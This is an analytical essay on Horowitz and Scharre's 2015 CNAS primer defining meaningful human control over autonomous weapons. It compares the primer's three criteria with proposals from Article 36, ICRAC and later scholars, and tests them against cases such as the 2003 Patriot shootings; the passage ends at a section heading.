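# Horowitz and Scharre's 2015 primer on meaningful human control in weapon systems

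## Where did the idea of meaningful human control over weapons come from?

*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* is a 16-page working paper by Michael Horowitz, then an associate professor of political science at the University of Pennsylvania, and Paul Scharre, then a fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. CNAS published it on 16 March 2015 with the subtitle "A Primer". Campaigners against "killer robots" had brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into use two years earlier. To work out what it could mean, Horowitz and Scharre looked at how armed forces already used their weapons. The primer is worth revisiting because states were still disputing the phrase at the United Nations in 2026, and because it gives a three-sentence definition that readers can test on real weapons.

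### Weapons that pick their own targets

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that, once activated, selects and engages (attacks) targets without further human intervention. "Select" is the harder term to define. Scharre and Horowitz defined it a month before the primer, in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015), according to what a person has decided. If a person has chosen the particular tank, ship or group of aircraft, and the weapon's electronics only help to hit it, the weapon is semi-autonomous. If a person has only sent the weapon out to find targets of a certain kind, it is autonomous. The armed drones in the news at the time were not autonomous weapons under this definition, because a pilot flew them remotely and a person controlled every use of a weapon.

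Two weapons for destroying enemy radars illustrate the difference between a weapon fired at a known target and one that searches for its own. The American HARM missile flies at more than 1,200 kilometres an hour over at most 90 kilometres, which gives it about four and a half minutes in the air. A crew that fired it without a known radar to aim at would waste it. The Israeli Harpy has a top speed of only 185 kilometres an hour but can cover 500 kilometres. It can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours and then dive into any radar that fits its criteria. Its sensor need not be more sophisticated than the HARM's, but the people who launch a Harpy do not know which radar it will hit.

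A human-supervised autonomous weapon engages targets on its own while a person watches and can stop it. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing such systems, mostly to protect ships, vehicles and bases. The American Aegis and Patriot air defences are examples. Rockets and missiles arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot, so people set the rules beforehand and the computer applies them. That speed also means the supervisor may be too late to prevent a wrong shot and able only to prevent the next one. In the usual shorthand, a person is "in the loop" when the weapon waits for a human to choose the target, "on the loop" when someone supervises, and "out of the loop" when nobody can step in.

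International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to all of these weapons. The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive relative to the military advantage. The rule on precautions requires them to take steps to limit civilian casualties. The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2014), told the United Nations that any new weapon must be capable of being used in line with all three, and asked whether the existing rules were clear enough for weapons of this kind. IHL does not specify how many civilian deaths a given military gain can justify. Commanders have to judge, and lawyers and governments disagree about how they should. Much of the argument over autonomous weapons is about whether a machine could make that judgment and whether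 it should be allowed to.

### A reply to the British government

In March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a British defence minister, assured the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. The note said it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data, without human approval. It described this as "entirely legal", provided someone could show that the controlling system had properly assessed the principles of IHL.

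Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that shares its name with the treaty article on legal reviews of new weapons, compared the two statements in *Killer Robots*, published in April 2013. It welcomed the minister's promise but pointed out that it excluded little. Nobody envisages using a weapon without a person having set at least some parameters of its mission. If that counts as human control, every autonomous weapon is already under human control. Article 36 therefore wanted a legal duty to keep each individual attack under *meaningful* human control, and a ban on weapons that make this impossible.

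The ministry's drafters had treated distinction and proportionality as problems that were hard for a machine to solve, and expected artificial intelligence to be good enough in less than 15 years. Article 36 thought they had misread the rules. It argued that a commander who weighs civilian deaths against military gain makes a moral choice, and that the law gets its force from people who could break it but choose to comply. On this view, software that did the weighing would change the law itself, however well it performed. This is more a philosophical claim than a reading of any treaty text, and it was only part of Article 36's case.

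Article 36 also feared that, without guidance on how tightly to limit a weapon's use, each new system could have a little less human control than the last. Ships already carried guns that fired at incoming missiles automatically, and some munitions used sensors to find vehicles. Defenders of such weapons could say that the operator understood the sensor and controlled where, or for how long, it was switched on. But the British doctrine didn't say how tight those limits should be.

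So it set out what control would require, under the headings of information, action and accountability, and left the list open to additions:

- The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the reasons for treating a given object as a target, the aims of the mission, and the immediate and longer-term effects of the weapon in that setting.
- A person has to start the attack by a positive action.
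- Those who assess the information and carry out the attack have to answer for the outcome.

Article 36 did not say how much information is adequate, though much depends on the answer. Accountability, the third requirement, differs from the other two because it depends on the institutions around the weapon as well as on the weapon. An operator can know enough and press the button deliberately, and still never answer for a mistake if no court or superior pursues it.

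Article 36's proposal called for human control over each individual attack. One attack may include several target objects, so a single decision could presumably cover a column of tanks. Article 36 wrote that control stops being meaningful once a system undertakes multiple attacks that each need their own timely consideration of the target, the context and the likely effects. This part of the proposal places the tightest limit on a machine that patrols for hours and can strike more than once. The limit is weaker than it could be because Article 36 did not explain where one attack ends and the next begins.

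The British government saw no need for a treaty because it considered existing IHL sufficient. Article 36 replied that if ministers believed fully autonomous weapons broke the existing rules, they should say so and support an instrument that made this explicit. If they believed the rules allowed such weapons, it argued, then the rules fell short of Britain's own policy and needed an addition. This is a good argument against a government that had just promised permanent human control. It is much weaker against a state that has made no such promise, and the next stage of the debate was among states.

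### Geneva, May 2014

People discussed "human control" before Article 36's paper. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), traced the concern to a 2010 statement by experts whom the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics, had brought together in Berlin. It also found the words "human control" in a 2012 US Department of Defense directive, and credited Article 36 with adding "meaningful".

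The new phrase soon reached diplomats. In April 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called for a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons, and campaigners then pressed for talks, as the Arms Control Association reported. Countries agreed to hold them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty whose parties had banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before anyone fielded them. The CCW works by consensus, so one objection would have stopped the talks, but no country objected. A four-day informal meeting of experts opened in Geneva on 13 May 2014.

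The fullest account of the meeting is in *Report on Activities* by Mary Wareham (2014), who counted representatives of 86 governments. Wareham coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wanted a ban, and she called meaningful human control over targeting and attack decisions the main point of common ground. She had reason as a campaigner to see it that way, but Horowitz and Scharre, who had no such stake, also described it as a major theme of the meeting, and UNIDIR found that many states had welcomed it as a basis for discussion. Wareham listed Austria, France, Germany, Mexico, Norway and the United Kingdom among the governments that stressed it. Only India and the United States seemed hesitant in the closing session. The American delegation referred instead to "appropriate" levels of human judgment, the language of the 2012 US directive.

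Participants agreed on the phrase more than on anything else. Five states called for a ban: Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan. The roboticist Ronald Arkin told the meeting that well-designed machines might behave more ethically than soldiers and save civilian lives. If so, it is harder to defend human control as a way of protecting civilians. The law professor Matthew Waxman warned that requiring meaningful human control could cast doubt on many systems already in service. Germany was sympathetic but asked what the phrase meant. Its ambassador, Michael Biontino, reported in his summary of the technical sessions that there was a widespread understanding that some sort of human control should remain, but no clear definition of what it should look like.

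ICRAC had offered an answer on the second day, in a statement that Horowitz and Scharre reproduce. It set three "minimum necessary standards". First, whoever commands or operates the weapon needs "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, and has to be in a position to notice and respond to any change there since the planning stage. Second, there must be active thought and enough time to deliberate on what the target is, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and what incidental or accidental harm may follow. Third, there must be a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

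ICRAC's standard requires much more than Article 36's. It calls for "full" awareness where Article 36 called for "adequate" information, and for deliberation, with time set aside for it, where Article 36 called for a positive action. It also adds the power to call off an attack. Horowitz and Scharre would object that few weapons in history, back to the sling and stone, could meet this standard. Both groups belonged to the campaign and wanted the same treaty, and Article 36's own staff were part of ICRAC, yet they had not settled how much control the phrase required.

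UNIDIR also noticed that it was unclear what humans were supposed to control, and posed the question as "Meaningful Human Control over ___?" Article 36 had always said "individual attacks", but others dropped those two words as they took up the phrase. Some people now meant control over weapon systems, and others meant control over their critical functions, such as selecting and attacking targets. Engineers can give people control over a weapon system by designing it to behave predictably and testing it well, without anyone having to approve particular strikes, whereas control over individual attacks requires a person's judgment each time. Two delegations could therefore both endorse meaningful human control and disagree about whether a given weapon was acceptable.

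UNIDIR saw some value in the phrase because diplomats without technical training could follow it, and it moved the conversation away from guesses about future technology. UNIDIR also thought a precise definition was not strictly necessary, since IHL already relies on terms such as "unnecessary suffering" that its treaties leave undefined. This argument has some merit, but those older terms are in binding treaties, and states in 2014 had not agreed that they wanted a rule about human control at all. UNIDIR offered the concept as a way to approach the discussion and said it did not solve the legal and technical problems. The problems it listed included how a person would keep control when an enemy jams the link to the weapon, and what happens when two well-equipped forces fight at machine speed.

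Meaningful human control was still undefined in November 2014, when the CCW's parties met to decide whether to continue their discussions. Article 36, in its *Remarks on autonomous weapons systems at CCW, 13 Nov 2014*, asked states to acknowledge that existing law implied a requirement of meaningful human control over every individual attack. The ICRC was more cautious in its statement to the *Meeting of States Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*. It said there appeared to be agreement that people must keep ultimate control over any weapon, and asked for more detailed work on what "adequate, meaningful, or appropriate" control would be.

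### The CNAS project

Scharre gave one of the opening technical talks in Geneva, on autonomy in existing weapons. In a later session, he said that meaningful human control implied an idealised world. In reality, he said, 23 nations were developing armed drones, and programmers were already writing code for what an aircraft should do when it lost contact with its operator.

CNAS took up the subject in its Ethical Autonomy project, with money from the John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation. The project's stated purpose was to help states, campaigners, academics and militaries think through autonomy in future weapons, and to balance ethics and strategic stability against technological opportunity and the needs of future warfare. It therefore weighed military usefulness from the start, which Article 36 and ICRAC did not. *Autonomous Weapon Systems at the United Nations* (Horowitz, Scharre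 and Sayler, 2014), a two-page handout for the November meeting, urged delegates to continue the talks and to work out what meaningful human control "actually entails".

The February 2015 introduction was the project's first working paper, and most of it is about definitions. In it, Scharre and Horowitz reasoned that people worried about autonomous weapons as a future development because such weapons generally did not exist yet. They concluded that a definition that included large numbers of existing weapons was almost certainly wrong. This reasoning is a sensible guide to what people mean by the term, but it is less obviously sound as a guide to what the law should allow, because an old, familiar weapon can still leave its operator with too little control.

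The primer followed in March as the second working paper, a month before the CCW's next round of talks. In Geneva, the ICRC had suggested studying current weapons with some autonomy in their critical functions to see how people understood and exercised meaningful human control in practice. Horowitz and Scharre took a similar approach and arrived at three criteria: operators make informed and conscious decisions, they have enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, and the weapon is tested and its operators are trained.

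## What does the primer argue, and how does it reach its three criteria?

Horowitz and Scharre begin by pointing out that "meaningful human control" has not been defined. They write that, at best, the debate will move on to what "meaningful" means and, at worst, states will build a flawed policy on an undefined phrase. So they ask what the phrase is for and what a usable definition would have to do, then derive their three criteria from how soldiers, pilots and sailors control their weapons now.

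### What would the phrase add to the law?

International humanitarian law already applies to every weapon, so a new term needs justification. Horowitz and Scharre found that people who use the term "meaningful human control" give two reasons for it.

Some regard meaningful human control as a principle for designing and using weapons so that people can comply with existing rules. They assume that the legal test for an attack stays the same whether a soldier attacks in person, launches a weapon from an unmanned aircraft or sends out a machine that picks its own targets. On this view, human control helps people use weapons lawfully but adds no separate requirement.

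Others take what Horowitz and Scharre call a more maximalist position. They consider the existing rules necessary but not sufficient, and want human control treated as a legal principle equal to distinction and proportionality. In their view, a weapon that could satisfy every current rule would still be illegal if people lacked meaningful control over it. Some of them, including the philosopher Peter Asaro, hold that the law has always implied this principle, and that nobody had to write it down while force always required a person's direct control.

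The two positions disagree about a hypothetical machine whose attacks are always lawful. Horowitz and Scharre ask the maximalists what problem such a machine would leave unsolved, and they collect three answers from the literature. They decline to say which position is right, but their introduction leans away from the maximalist one, since it describes the basic purpose of meaningful human control as helping to ensure that people use weapons in line with international law.

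### Accountability, moral responsibility and controllability

The accountability gap is the most prominent of the three concerns. An autonomous weapon could meet every legal requirement when it works properly, then malfunction and hit the wrong target. People would have designed, tested, built and launched it, but nobody would have chosen that target. Horowitz and Scharre think it is possible that no one would be responsible for the error, and they cite a real example from 2003, when the Patriot system destroyed two friendly aircraft.

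Moral responsibility is a separate issue because it arises even when the weapon doesn't malfunction. Machines are not moral agents. A person who uses an autonomous weapon to commit a war crime is the criminal, and the weapon is only a tool. This remains true only if people stay morally responsible for what the weapon does. Some writers, including Article 36, also want a person to weigh civilian deaths against military advantage, even if a machine could do so lawfully.

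In *Autonomous Weapons at the UN*, a handout for the April meeting, Scharre, Horowitz and Sayler (2015) explained what might follow if people shifted that responsibility onto machines. Armed forces might use the weapons more often and kill more people overall, even if each strike was more precise. Soldiers sometimes hold their fire when the law would let them kill, and a machine might not. The handout also gave the opposite argument, that emotion leads people to commit war crimes and a machine programmed to follow IHL might kill fewer people. Nobody had evidence in 2015 to show which effect would be larger.

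The third concern is controllability. Armed forces generally don't want weapons they cannot control, and some history supports this. Scharre's two-part post from July 2014, *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force*, describes an American anti-ship missile of the 1980s that could search for Soviet ships over the horizon. The Navy retired it in the 1990s. Officers told him, anecdotally, that nobody had properly understood how to use it, because a crew that didn't know where the Soviet ships were had no way of knowing where to fire it. A newer version of the Harpy, the Israeli radar-hunting weapon, lets a person choose the target.

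Horowitz and Scharre, however, do not think self-interest is enough. Some militaries tolerate more risk than others, and one that fears falling behind a rival may accept less control than it would like. A faulty autonomous weapon could also do more damage than an ordinary one, since it could attack many wrong targets.

### What a usable definition has to do

Horowitz and Scharre then set practical tests for a definition of meaningful human control. It should not rule out weapons that armed forces use without controversy, least of all those that make civilian casualties less likely. It has to work for soldiers storming a building, aircraft attacking a formation, and submarines, and it has to reflect how people make decisions in battle. It should also identify what is new about autonomy.

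Horowitz and Scharre give two arguments for the test about existing weapons. The political argument is that states won't adopt a definition that takes away weapons they consider acceptable. That is probably true, but it is only a prediction about what governments will sign. The better argument is that a standard that large parts of today's arsenals would fail has probably missed what worries campaigners about future weapons. Horowitz and Scharre had already used this second argument in February to define autonomous weapons.

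ICRAC's "minimum necessary standards" fail this test. They require "full" awareness of the target area, which attackers have lacked since at least the invention of the catapult. They also require a way to abort the attack, which only recent weapons have made possible. The newest Tomahawk cruise missile had a communications link that let its operators redirect it in flight, as Scharre and Horowitz noted in their February paper, but some cruise missiles can fly for hours without anyone having a live view of the target. The commander then judges the risk to civilians beforehand, from the nature of the target and its location.

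Scharre had put it more bluntly in 2014, writing that he found it hard to take ICRAC's definition seriously as a minimum and that, on a strict reading, "virtually every weapon since the invention of the catapult would be banned". ICRAC had also asked for enough time to deliberate. The primer contains no separate reply to that demand, though several of its examples involve people who have only seconds or less to decide.

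Horowitz and Scharre keep one idea from both campaign groups, that a person should take *informed* action. They prefer Article 36's "adequate" information to ICRAC's "full" awareness because that standard matches how people fight. They look to current practice to determine how much information is adequate.

### How people control weapons today

Horowitz and Scharre's first example is a commander who sends a squad into a building to kill enemy fighters. The senior officer who set the rules of engagement made a decision, and so did the local commander who approved the mission and each soldier who fired. They treat all of these decisions as meaningful. The officers may have had time to think about the consequences, but a soldier entering a room may have a fraction of a second to tell a civilian from a combatant.

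Responsibility also varies when aircraft attack targets on the ground. For a planned strike on a fixed target, lawyers, staff and commanders choose the target and the pilot carries out their decision. If a threat appears during the mission, the pilot may have to decide alone and very quickly. When aircraft support troops, a qualified controller on the ground may be mainly responsible for the decision. In each case the pilot depends on sensors and computers to find the target and guide the weapon.

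At sea, crews firing beyond visual range rely on computers to find and identify targets, and the missile or torpedo then steers itself. As early as the Second World War, German submarine crews would find a ship and fire a Wren torpedo at it. The torpedo ran straight for 400 metres, then homed in on propeller noise.

Air-to-air combat beyond visual range works in much the same way, and the missile example below covers it in detail.

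Human-supervised defences against rockets and missiles are the hardest to fit within the idea of human control, because nobody approves each shot. People decide the rules of engagement, switch the system on, watch it and switch it off if the situation changes. Horowitz and Scharre write that at least 30 countries "possess" such defences. Their February count had included systems still in development, but South Africa is the only one of the 30 without a listed system in service. The US Navy introduced one such defence, the Phalanx gun, in 1980, and 25 navies were using it by 2015.

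The record is reassuring only within limits that Scharre and Horowitz described. Armed forces had used these systems to protect bases and vehicles with people in them. The systems fired at missiles, rockets and aircraft and did not target people as such, although an aircraft may well have a crew. Operators were close enough to disable the systems by hand if the software failed. A weapon that patrolled a wide area would carry a different level of risk, so we can infer little about it from decades of acceptance of guns on ships' decks.

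Horowitz and Scharre find that in all these cases, someone makes an informed, conscious decision to use the weapon and has enough information to judge whether the action is lawful. No one person needs all the information. A pilot can rely on the planners who chose the target, but this must not become "blind trust", and each person is accountable for their own part. Operators also have effective control over weapons they cannot recall, because training has taught them how the weapons behave and what their limits are.

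In a memo for the first Geneva meeting, Article 36 (2014) had also wanted states to start from existing weapons, but it was less willing to assume that those weapons were under adequate control. The two sides disagreed about the sensor-fuzed weapon, which an aircraft releases over enemy vehicles. It scatters small munitions that fire at any hot object they detect below. Scharre held that the pilot chooses the target by deciding to attack a particular group of vehicles. He added that if a pilot released the weapon blindly over an area, the weapon would be selecting its own targets.

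Article 36 noted that the sensor could misidentify a tractor, a lorry or a school bus as a tank, because they also have warm engines. Neither manufacturers nor governments had published which civilian objects might match the weapon's target profile. Without that information, Article 36 found it hard to accept that states were fully applying existing law. This is a fair objection to treating current practice as the benchmark, because operators who don't know what else a sensor will identify as a target may lack adequate information about a weapon that nobody is trying to ban.

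### The criteria

Horowitz and Scharre give meaningful human control three "essential components":

1. Operators make "informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons".
2. They have "sufficient information to ensure the lawfulness of the action they are taking", judged by their knowledge of the target, the weapon and the circumstances.
3. Developers design and test the weapon, and operators receive proper training, "to ensure effective control over the use of the weapon".

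The criteria on decisions and information are meant to address worries about accountability and moral responsibility. If an identifiable person decided to use lethal force and knew enough to judge whether it was lawful, that person can answer for it, even if someone else pulled the trigger. The criterion on design, testing and training deals with controllability. Horowitz and Scharre based it on UNIDIR's list of relevant factors, such as how predictable a system is and how far it can move, and on the design requirements in the 2012 US directive. Scharre worked on that policy while at the Pentagon.

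Article 36's proposal made accountability a separate requirement, whereas Horowitz and Scharre expect it to follow once the other conditions hold. They reason that people who decide knowingly are responsible for what they do, and therefore accountable. But a responsible person may never have to answer for a strike, so accountability doesn't necessarily follow. Horowitz and Scharre concede that more work is needed to determine how to ensure accountability in different situations.

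The information criterion is also loosely worded. Information cannot "ensure" that an attack is lawful, since a well-informed commander can still order a crime. Elsewhere in the paper, Horowitz and Scharre write that people need enough information to *assess* lawfulness, which makes better sense and is presumably what they meant. Article 36 had proposed a similar standard in a memo a year earlier. Under that standard, those who plan or decide on an attack should have enough information and control to predict how the weapon will operate and what it will do in that individual attack, so that they can make the legal judgments. Horowitz and Scharre's criterion does not explicitly mention prediction, and it refers to an "action" rather than an individual attack.

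### The missile and the light bulb

A fighter pilot may have a few seconds to decide whether to fire at an aircraft too far away to see. Everything the pilot knows about it comes from machines, usually a radar. According to Scharre, the decision draws on the other aircraft's altitude and speed, electronic signals that help tell friend from foe, and the pilot's understanding of the wider situation. Some missiles lock on to the target before launch. Others launch without any data on the particular aircraft, fly to a point in the sky, then switch on their seekers and search for anything that fits their parameters. In the cases Scharre described, the pilot cannot recall the missile after firing.

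Horowitz and Scharre use this example in *Defining “Meaningful Human Control” Over Autonomous Weapons*, their 2015 Just Security post summarising the primer, to show that control can be meaningful even when machines supply all the information and guide the missile. The pilot makes a conscious decision, which meets the criterion on decisions. The radar picture, identification signals and knowledge of the situation give the pilot the information needed for a legal judgment, if they are good enough in the particular case.

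The criterion on testing and training matters most for a missile that locks on after launch. Such a missile may be unable to distinguish the pilot's intended target from another aircraft that fits its parameters. The pilot has to fire it so that only the intended target will be in the seeker's field of view when the seeker switches on. This requires established tactics and a missile that behaves as expected. ICRAC's standard would rule the shot out because there is no way to call it off.

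Horowitz and Scharre consider a person in a room who presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on, firing a weapon each time. They borrow the case from Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), which uses it to show that having a person "in the loop" does not guarantee meaningful control, and they also cite Asaro. They contrast it with the opposite extreme of someone killing an enemy with a sword or bare hands.

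The person at the button acts deliberately, but the decision is not informed, so it fails the first criterion. It also fails the second, because the person knows nothing about the target or the context. Meeting the third criterion would not make the control meaningful, even if engineers had tested the weapon thoroughly and trained the operator to respond within half a second.

A pilot firing on a radar contact also presses a button after a signal from a machine. The difference is that the pilot combines the signal with other knowledge and can decide not to fire. This suggests why the criteria on decisions and information need to be separate. A pilot who fired at every contact without thinking might have all the necessary information on the display and still not make an informed, conscious decision.

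Supervised missile defences are harder to classify because their operators take no action to engage each target. These systems meet the criteria only if the informed decision is the earlier one to set the rules and switch the system on.

### Where the authors stop

Horowitz and Scharre recognize this difficulty but do not resolve it. Meaningful control could lie with the commander who sets the rules of engagement or with the one who orders a particular attack. It could also depend on engineers, who can design a weapon so that lawful use is possible. The choice matters because, if setting the rules is enough, the criteria could allow a weapon to make many attacks based on one well-informed decision.

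Article 36 had chosen the individual attack because IHL applies, and commanders have to make legal judgments, at that level. It also acknowledged that states would need to discuss where one attack ends. Horowitz and Scharre cite Article 36's memo but don't take up this argument. They ask whether control over individual attacks is required, why or why not, and how the answer would affect accountability, moral responsibility and controllability.

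Horowitz and Scharre also leave the legal status of meaningful human control undecided, and ask whether it is "even the right concept" for thinking about autonomous weapons. In the Just Security post, they called the three criteria "merely a starting point".

By the time the CCW's experts met again in April 2015, many countries supported meaningful human control, others wanted to explore it, and some found it vague and unhelpful. CNAS's *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), delivered on 15 April, presented the criteria as features of human control over weapons "today" and added that testing should take place in a realistic operating environment. The statement described the criteria as a way to understand control over weapons "that are not autonomous", although the primer's survey had included supervised autonomous defences. CNAS took no position on whether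 the concept was useful or necessary, or whether the CCW should adopt it.

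## Can the three criteria tell acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones?

Horowitz and Scharre derived their criteria from weapons that armed forces already used, so those weapons are almost guaranteed to meet them. This makes the criteria a weak test of current practice.

Horowitz and Scharre's defence is the point they made against ICRAC, that we learn nothing about autonomy from a standard hardly any weapon has met. But that doesn't mean every weapon in service has to pass. A few existing weapons could fail to meet a definition that still identifies what is new.

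Land mines are the obvious test case, but the primer's survey of current weapons omits them. Adam Cook, a US Air Force lawyer, notes in *Taming Killer Robots* (2019) that people often consider the antipersonnel mine the most basic autonomous weapon, because it "selects" its victim without anyone's involvement. He writes that mines have killed more than 23,000 people in Afghanistan since 1979. A soldier may consciously decide to lay a mine, know the ground and be well trained, and the mine may still kill a child decades later.

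Armed forces have also had doubts about weapons they already owned. In one mode, the British Brimstone missile searches for targets inside a "kill box" that the operator marks out. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), report that an earlier version had only this mode, which did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. The Royal Air Force urgently requested a laser-guided version so that a person could choose the target. "Current practice" therefore includes disagreement among users.

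### How much information is "sufficient"?

The criterion on information does not limit how large an area a weapon may search, how long it may search, or how many targets it may hit. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof predicted in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016) that under the primer's definition, states would argue about "informed decisions", "sufficient information" and "proper training" instead of "meaningful".

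Richard Moyes, the managing partner of Article 36, tried to be more specific in a 2016 background paper, *Key Elements of Meaningful Human Control*, which drew on work with Heather Roff. Moyes proposed four elements:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent to its users;
- accurate information about the outcome the commander wants, the weapon, and the place where it will operate;
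- timely human judgment and action, with the potential to intervene in time;
- accountability "to a certain standard".

Much of this overlaps with the primer, but Moyes also explains why area and time matter. To predict what a weapon will do, a commander has to understand its surroundings. A larger area contains more to understand, and over a longer period people come and go, or the commander's aims change. More area and more time therefore mean less control when the surroundings are equally complex. But a large stretch of open sea may be easier to understand than a small area of land.

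Moyes gives no maximum for either. One example in the paper is a weapon that attacks each vehicle in a group of fighting vehicles. That might be reasonable if the group is in a confined area that the commander knows. As the vehicles spread out, the commander knows less about what is around them, and at some point can no longer make a reasonable legal judgment. Moyes concedes that neither the law nor the four elements set that point.

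Cook's test is closer to something a military lawyer could use to review a weapon. It has three factors. Time is the period from when nobody can abort or divert the weapon until the last moment it could strike. Geography covers the size of the area and what is in it. Discernment is the weapon's ability to identify what it is about to hit. At the high end, the weapon can also determine whether harm to bystanders would stay within limits that a person set before launch. A weapon that does badly on one or two factors has to do well on the rest.

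The AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile, does well because it flies for only a few minutes, stays within roughly 100 kilometres of its launch point and tracks a designated aircraft. Antipersonnel mines do badly on time and discernment and would usually fail. Cook puts a planned American unmanned vessel in between, because it could reportedly hunt submarines for up to 90 days without human contact. The navy could improve the vessel's result by making it check in regularly, shrinking its patrol area or narrowing its list of targets.

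Cook doesn't weight the factors and admits that states would probably exploit the grey area, though he points out that proportionality is just as vague. A bigger problem is that good discernment can compensate for a long period without human control. It is odd for a test of human control to allow a weapon more freedom because it has become better at choosing targets itself.

Daniele Amoroso, a professor of international law, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of technology, reject a single standard for all weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* (2019), an earlier report for ICRAC, list five levels of control, adapted from Noel Sharkey:

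1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target and a person has to approve it.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can stop it.
5. A program selects and attacks targets according to the goals of the mission, with no further human involvement.

Levels 1 and 2 are the default for every weapon, but states could agree on exceptions depending on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. Level 3 might be enough for a planned strike on a known target, if the operator confirms that nothing relevant has changed. In the 2021 version, level 4 is acceptable only for defences against objects such as incoming missiles. The ability to loiter, learn or swarm is a reason for stricter control. Amoroso and Tamburrini rule out level 5 unless the limits on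 time and space are so tight that the operator is really making the targeting decisions.

Amoroso and Tamburrini both belong to ICRAC, and their exceptions would let navies keep their Phalanx guns, which answers much of Horowitz and Scharre's complaint about ICRAC's 2014 standard. The proposal's political weakness is that a strict default binds nobody until states adopt it, and Amoroso and Tamburrini acknowledge that major military powers, including the United States, have resisted a binding rule.

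Crootof worries more about a standard that is too strict. She sees some benefit in vagueness, because states can agree on a principle first and work out its content through practice, as they have with the ban on weapons that are "by nature indiscriminate". But she wants existing IHL to serve as an "interpretative floor", meaning that states should reject any definition of human control that increases the risk to soldiers and civilians. Her example is a commander who can attack with either a precision-guided munition or a piloted bomber. The bomber may keep a person closer to the attack, but the guided weapon is often more accurate, so it needs less force and is less likely to kill bystanders.

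Crootof's floor is a good reason to reject definitions like ICRAC's original one. It helps less against a government that interprets "sufficient information" very loosely, because that government will probably also claim that its attacks comply with IHL.

### Does someone have to control each attack?

Horowitz and Scharre left this question open. Article 36 argues from the structure of IHL that humans must control each attack. The rules on precautions in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, apply to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". These are people, who must verify the target, assess the military advantage in the circumstances at the time, and cancel the attack if necessary. Moyes concludes that a machine may not go from one attack to the next without a new human judgment.

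He also worries that autonomy will stretch the meaning of "an attack". If commanders judged only the legality of a whole operation, they could approve it because its expected overall result was lawful, even though some of its strikes were not. National weapons reviews would offer little protection, because the reviewers would be applying the same stretched meaning.

The first objection is about speed. Crootof argues that making a missile defence wait for a person could put troops at greater risk, and that waiting would also be dangerous in cyber defence. Cook gives the example of battles between swarms, in which nobody could assign a target to every interceptor. The Dutch government has favoured a "wider loop", in which commanders exercise control when they plan an operation. Amoroso and Tamburrini think this may work for targets known in advance, but not for those that appear during the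 mission.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because on Article 36's view a ship's gun firing at a volley of missiles could be carrying out a single attack. The need for speed is a good reason to let a machine choose among targets that arrive together, but not to let it search for new ones for hours, when there is time to ask a person. The harder case is a weapon that cannot contact its operators because an enemy is jamming its communications. Cook lists such jamming among the main reasons armed forces would want full autonomy.

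### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) report in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* that three people died in a cascade of human and machine failures. It began with an error in an automated decision aid, and the Army's habit of relying on automated settings made it worse. Friendly aircraft accounted for 18% of Patriot's engagements in the campaign.

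In early 2004 the chief of air defence artillery, Michael Vane, had the Army Research Laboratory investigate the shootings. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* reports that Vane was concerned about a "lack of vigilance" among Patriot crews and their "unwarranted trust in automation". The researchers read documents, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train. They recommended changes to training and to command and control. The Army's board of inquiry wanted to reconsider how much expertise people need to operate such a lethal system.

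People had set the rules and switched the system on, but under the primer's criteria that falls far short of an informed decision to fire at a Tornado. A crew that simply trusts its display is closer to the person who presses a button when a light comes on than to the fighter pilot who weighs a radar contact against other knowledge.

The criterion on information is hard to apply because the system gave its crews wrong information. Horowitz and Scharre do not specify whether "sufficient" information has to be true. If it does, we may only find out after the shot whether the criterion was met. If it doesn't, a crew could meet the criterion and still destroy a friendly aircraft. The criterion also concerns lawfulness, and IHL's targeting rules protect civilians rather than a force's own pilots.

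The criterion on testing and training fits the Army's findings best. Yet Horowitz and Scharre treat supervised defences such as Patriot as being under meaningful human control, while also citing the 2003 shootings as an accountability problem. These two positions can be consistent if the criteria apply to a particular crew using a weapon under particular rules. A Patriot with an expert crew might then pass while an identical one with a complacent crew fails. On this reading, the criteria can distinguish acceptable from unacceptable uses of a weapon, but they cannot be used to list acceptable weapons.

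Better crews would not prevent every accident. Ding (2024) examined four cases, including the Patriot shootings, and found that software decisions by senior procurement officials and contractors were central to the risk of accidents, although human error also played a part. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the American advocacy group ARI argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service, so it wants certification before the government awards a contract. The primer's criterion covers design and testing, but it doesn't specify who should check them or when.

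Crootof also doubts that informed decisions close the accountability gap. A well-informed operator could launch a well-tested weapon that unexpectedly causes what would be a serious violation of IHL. Everyone would know who was in charge, but she argues that international criminal law requires wilful action, so no court could convict that person. She proposes a system of "war torts" that would hold states liable and compensate victims.

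### A weapon that searches for hours

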